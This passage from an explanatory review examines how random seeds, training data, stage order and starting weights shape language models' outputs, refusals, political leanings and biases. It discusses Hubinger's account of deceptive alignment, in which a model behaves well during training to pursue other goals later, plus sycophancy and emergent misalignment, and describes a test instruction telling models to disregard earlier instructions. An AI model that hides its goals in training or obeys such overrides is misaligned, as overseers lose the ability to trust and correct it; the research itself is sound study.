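| Then GRPO, then DPO | 0.056 | 0.018 | 0.076 |

The data affected the score far more than the seed did. With supervised fine-tuning alone, Llama's score was 0.26 when 40 percent of the answers were Democratic and 0.72 when 60 percent were. This 0.46 difference is about 11 times the typical variation between seeds. The models exaggerated whichever side was in the majority with all three seeds.

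GRPO produced more variation than supervised fine-tuning in two of the three models, and Liu and colleagues suggest that its sampled answers are one possible reason. The evidence for this is weak. The sequence that ends with GRPO and then DPO has both the second-lowest and the highest figure in the table. Each figure also comes from only three seeds, and all 11 mixtures shared a single run of the earlier stages for each seed, so one unusual early stage could affect every score that followed.

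### When the run matters more than the reward

In one reinforcement-learning study, the random seed mattered more than the choice of reward. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. One version of the reward counted only correct decisions, while the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the model's written reasoning.

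To measure this dependence, they interfered with the reasoning in two ways. Before the reinforcement learning, cutting off the second half changed 27.7 percent of the model's decisions. Replacing the removed reasoning with meaningless filler changed 40.3 percent. The difference, 0.126, estimates how much the content of the reasoning mattered, apart from the mere presence of some text. Mendi and Bent then compared three runs with each reward:

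| Run | Reward for correct decisions | Reward with the reasoning bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.046 | +0.080 |
| 2 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| 3 | +0.110 | +0.063 |
| Average | +0.029 | +0.084 |

The runs in the first column span 0.180, more than three times the difference between the two averages. Someone who saw only the second runs would conclude that the bonus worked very well, and someone who saw only the third would conclude that it backfired. Each of the six results was statistically significant because the test treated conversations as the sample, but comparing two rewards requires a sample of training runs.

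Reinforcement learning sometimes produces more consistent results. *SD-Search* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer questions using a search tool. Over five seeds, its average accuracy was 42.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. A similar method varied equally little. Like the ordinary test scores of the BERT copies, these averages measure something close to what training rewarded. Mendi and Bent's first reward didn't depend on whether the model used reasoning, so its use of reasoning could differ between runs.

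### Seed, order and starting model

"Path dependence" often refers to any of three kinds of variation. Two models can differ by chance when only their random seeds differ, because they went through the same training stages in a different order, or because the same further training started from different models. Only the first kind is accidental, since a developer can choose the order of training and the starting model.

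*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of the starting model's influence. Mao and colleagues took two saved versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on a more selective mix of text. They trained both versions on exactly the same written answers to arithmetic problems, with the same rewards. The rewards were random, so they carried no information about which answers were right. Mao and colleagues ran each combination 16 times.

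| Source of the answers | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same answers and rewards, so the difference must come from the starting model. Chance also had a large effect. In the second row, one run reached 80 percent although the average gain was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 runs must have ended at about 14 percent on average, almost where they began.

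These two versions already differed in accuracy before the training, but Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, compared models that looked alike. They trained copies of a partly pretrained model on a final 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), using a different kind of text for each copy, then gave all the copies the same post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, a copy last pretrained on ordinary web pages and one last pretrained on discussions of harmful requests refused such requests at rates within about a point of each other. DPO training on general preferences then reduced refusals by 32.2 points in the first copy and 24.0 in the second. The difference of 8.2 points had a standard deviation of only 0.9 across three seeds.

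The order of the training text also mattered, since the safety text protected refusals only when it came at the end of pretraining. The effect almost disappeared when the safety text was a very small share of what the model had read.

Other studies find that order also matters in more ordinary training. *Commutator Memory* (2026) reports that two rounds of training leave a trace in the weights, and that swapping the rounds reverses the trace even though the content and amount of training stay the same. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, models trained with DPO and then GRPO exaggerated the majority opinion less than models trained in the reverse order. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a reason to expect order to matter. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, so an earlier stage changes the data that the next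 stage uses.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) compared how much the starting model, the fine-tuning data and the seed affect a model's biases. They tested 32 biases known from human psychology, such as choosing differently when a question gives a treatment's survival rate instead of its death rate. They fine-tuned two models on each other's data as well as their own, with three seeds each. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning data, and the seed added a little variation.

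### Hubinger's two pictures of training

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger explained why it matters whether training is path dependent. The talk concerns models that behave well during training in order to get through it and pursue some other goal later. As in CoinRun, a model's goal can't be inferred from its good behavior in training, so predicting the goal requires knowing which of the possible solutions training tends to find.

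If path dependence is high, the answer depends on what the model learns first. One has to trace the steps by which a model could acquire a goal, count them, and check whether each improves performance enough for training to favor it. If path dependence is low, runs that start differently end at much the same solution, which Hubinger thinks would be roughly the simplest one that fits the data. One can then compare the finished solutions and ignore how training reached them.

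Hubinger cited the BERT copies as evidence for high path dependence, along with reinforcement learning, where the same setup sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. As evidence for low path dependence, he cited networks that do poorly at arithmetic for a long time and then learn an exact method. He also cited work suggesting that training finds a given solution about as often as one would by drawing random weights and keeping only those that perform well. He leaned slightly toward low path dependence but considered both plausible.

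If path dependence is low, one training run is a good guide to the next, and companies that use similar methods should get models with similar goals. But a change late in training could erase whatever an inspection found halfway through. If path dependence is high, an early inspection is more informative and early corrections are more likely to last, but a second run, or another company's, may turn out differently.

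A later post by Hubinger and Vivek Hebbar, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, points out that consistency over time and consistency between runs need not be opposites. A model might be unpredictable halfway through training and still end up like every other run. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, can lack consistency over time. According to *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), the pattern of sycophantic answers late in pretraining can predict little about the finished model, because post-training changes which questions bring them out, so inspecting a model early for this trait could be misleading.

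The 100 copies of BERT behaved similarly on ordinary sentences but differently on unusual ones, so path dependence was low where training constrained the answer and high where it didn't. Even when seeds agree, a model's goals may still depend on how developers train it. In Lu and colleagues' work, models trained with different seeds agreed closely, but changing the last portion of the training text affected the outcome several times as much as changing the seed did.

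The training method also affects how much a trained model depends on its starting weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) varied the size of the starting weights in networks that classify images. With a simple training method and small steps, accuracy on new images varied by 26.5 points, although every network had learned its training images almost perfectly. Much longer training left this gap almost unchanged. The gap was 4 to 5 points with methods that adapt the size of each step, which are standard for language models. The experiment averaged over seeds, so it doesn't measure variation between them, but it shows that more training doesn't always erase the effects of the starting weights.

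### Do larger models converge?

The most direct evidence that size makes models more alike comes from pretraining. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using five seeds for each. They measured how differently two models predicted the next token with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

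$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\,\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

Here $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to the token $s$. The divergence is 0 if the models agree exactly. If one model gives two possible words a probability of 0.5 each and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.74 bits.

The models began alike because they all predicted almost at random. They became more alike over roughly the first 256 training steps, as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged until about step 2,000 as they learned to use context, even though every model was getting better at prediction. After that, the larger models slowly converged again. The smallest models never really did, and ended about as different from one another as they had been at the start.

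Models with different seeds came to agree well on common words and grammatical words such as "the", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare words, they ended further apart than they began. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found a similar pattern in grammar. Models trained with three different seeds mostly agreed, with an average gap of 0.061 between the best and worst on a scale from 0 to 1, but they tended to disagree more on constructions they learned less well.

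There is also some evidence of convergence after fine-tuning. Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many other ways. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) describes varying the schedule of one such fine-tuning to try to reach a solution without this wider bad behavior. Among the runs that learned the narrow task equally well, none behaved clearly better in general.

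These studies make it likely that larger models trained alike will agree on most of what they say, but they are much weaker evidence that the models will share goals. The largest model in Fehlauer and colleagues' comparison is very small by current standards, and an average over ordinary text gives little weight to the rare situations where two goals would lead to different actions. Most of the fine-tuning studies also used the same pretrained model for every seed, so they leave out any differences pretraining might produce.

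Three seeds are also too few to reliably find an uncommon outcome. If one run in 20 ended up with a different goal, there would be an 86 percent chance of seeing no such run among three, and a 60 percent chance of seeing none among ten. With 100 runs, the chance falls below 1 percent. Even if a third of runs were different, as with goal-trackers among rats, there would be a 30 percent chance of seeing none among three.

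### Different answers and different values

A gap between two models' answers may be too small or too erratic to count as a difference in values. Liu and colleagues used 200 party questions, split into two sets, so a typical seed difference of 0.04 in the agreement score amounts to a handful of questions. If the models were nearly undecided on those questions, a slight nudge would change their answers. Similarly, a model that complies with more harmful requests may care less about harm, or it may only have become worse at recognizing when to refuse.

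A value should also show up beyond the questions that revealed it. Some of the opinions that Liu and colleagues trained into their models did carry over, though more weakly, to survey questions that were not in the training data. They also passed to smaller models trained only on the first models' answers to questions about arithmetic, general knowledge and common sense. But these opinions came from deliberately lopsided data, and the seed comparison did not test whether the small differences between seeds carry over in the same way.

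The reverse can also happen, with models that give similar answers but differ in how easily those answers can be changed. Liu and colleagues took versions of Llama that leaned Democratic after two stages of training and grouped them by how they had leaned after the first. They then tried to switch the models to Republican answers, either by telling them to disregard their earlier instructions and pick those answers or by partly undoing the second stage's changes to their weights.

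| Leaning after the first stage | Answers switched by the instruction | Answers switched by weakening the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 13% |
| Democratic | 14% | 1% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% |

Each row averages only a few models, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the models that had first leaned Republican were the hardest to sway with words and the easiest to change through their weights. A survey of their opinions would not have shown this. These differences came from training data that the researchers chose, but different random seeds could in principle produce similar hidden differences.

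Researchers could test for that with methods similar to those used on the rats. They would train many copies with different seeds, then test each copy with reworded questions, with choices that require giving up some reward, under pressure to change its answer, and after further training. If a copy that stood out on one measure also stood out on the others, the seed would have changed something more general than a few answers. Sign-trackers passed a test of this kind when they worked for the lever in a new way. The seed studies described here mostly compare copies on one kind of test at a time, so they show that seeds change models' answers and behavior but don't yet show that seeds change models' values.
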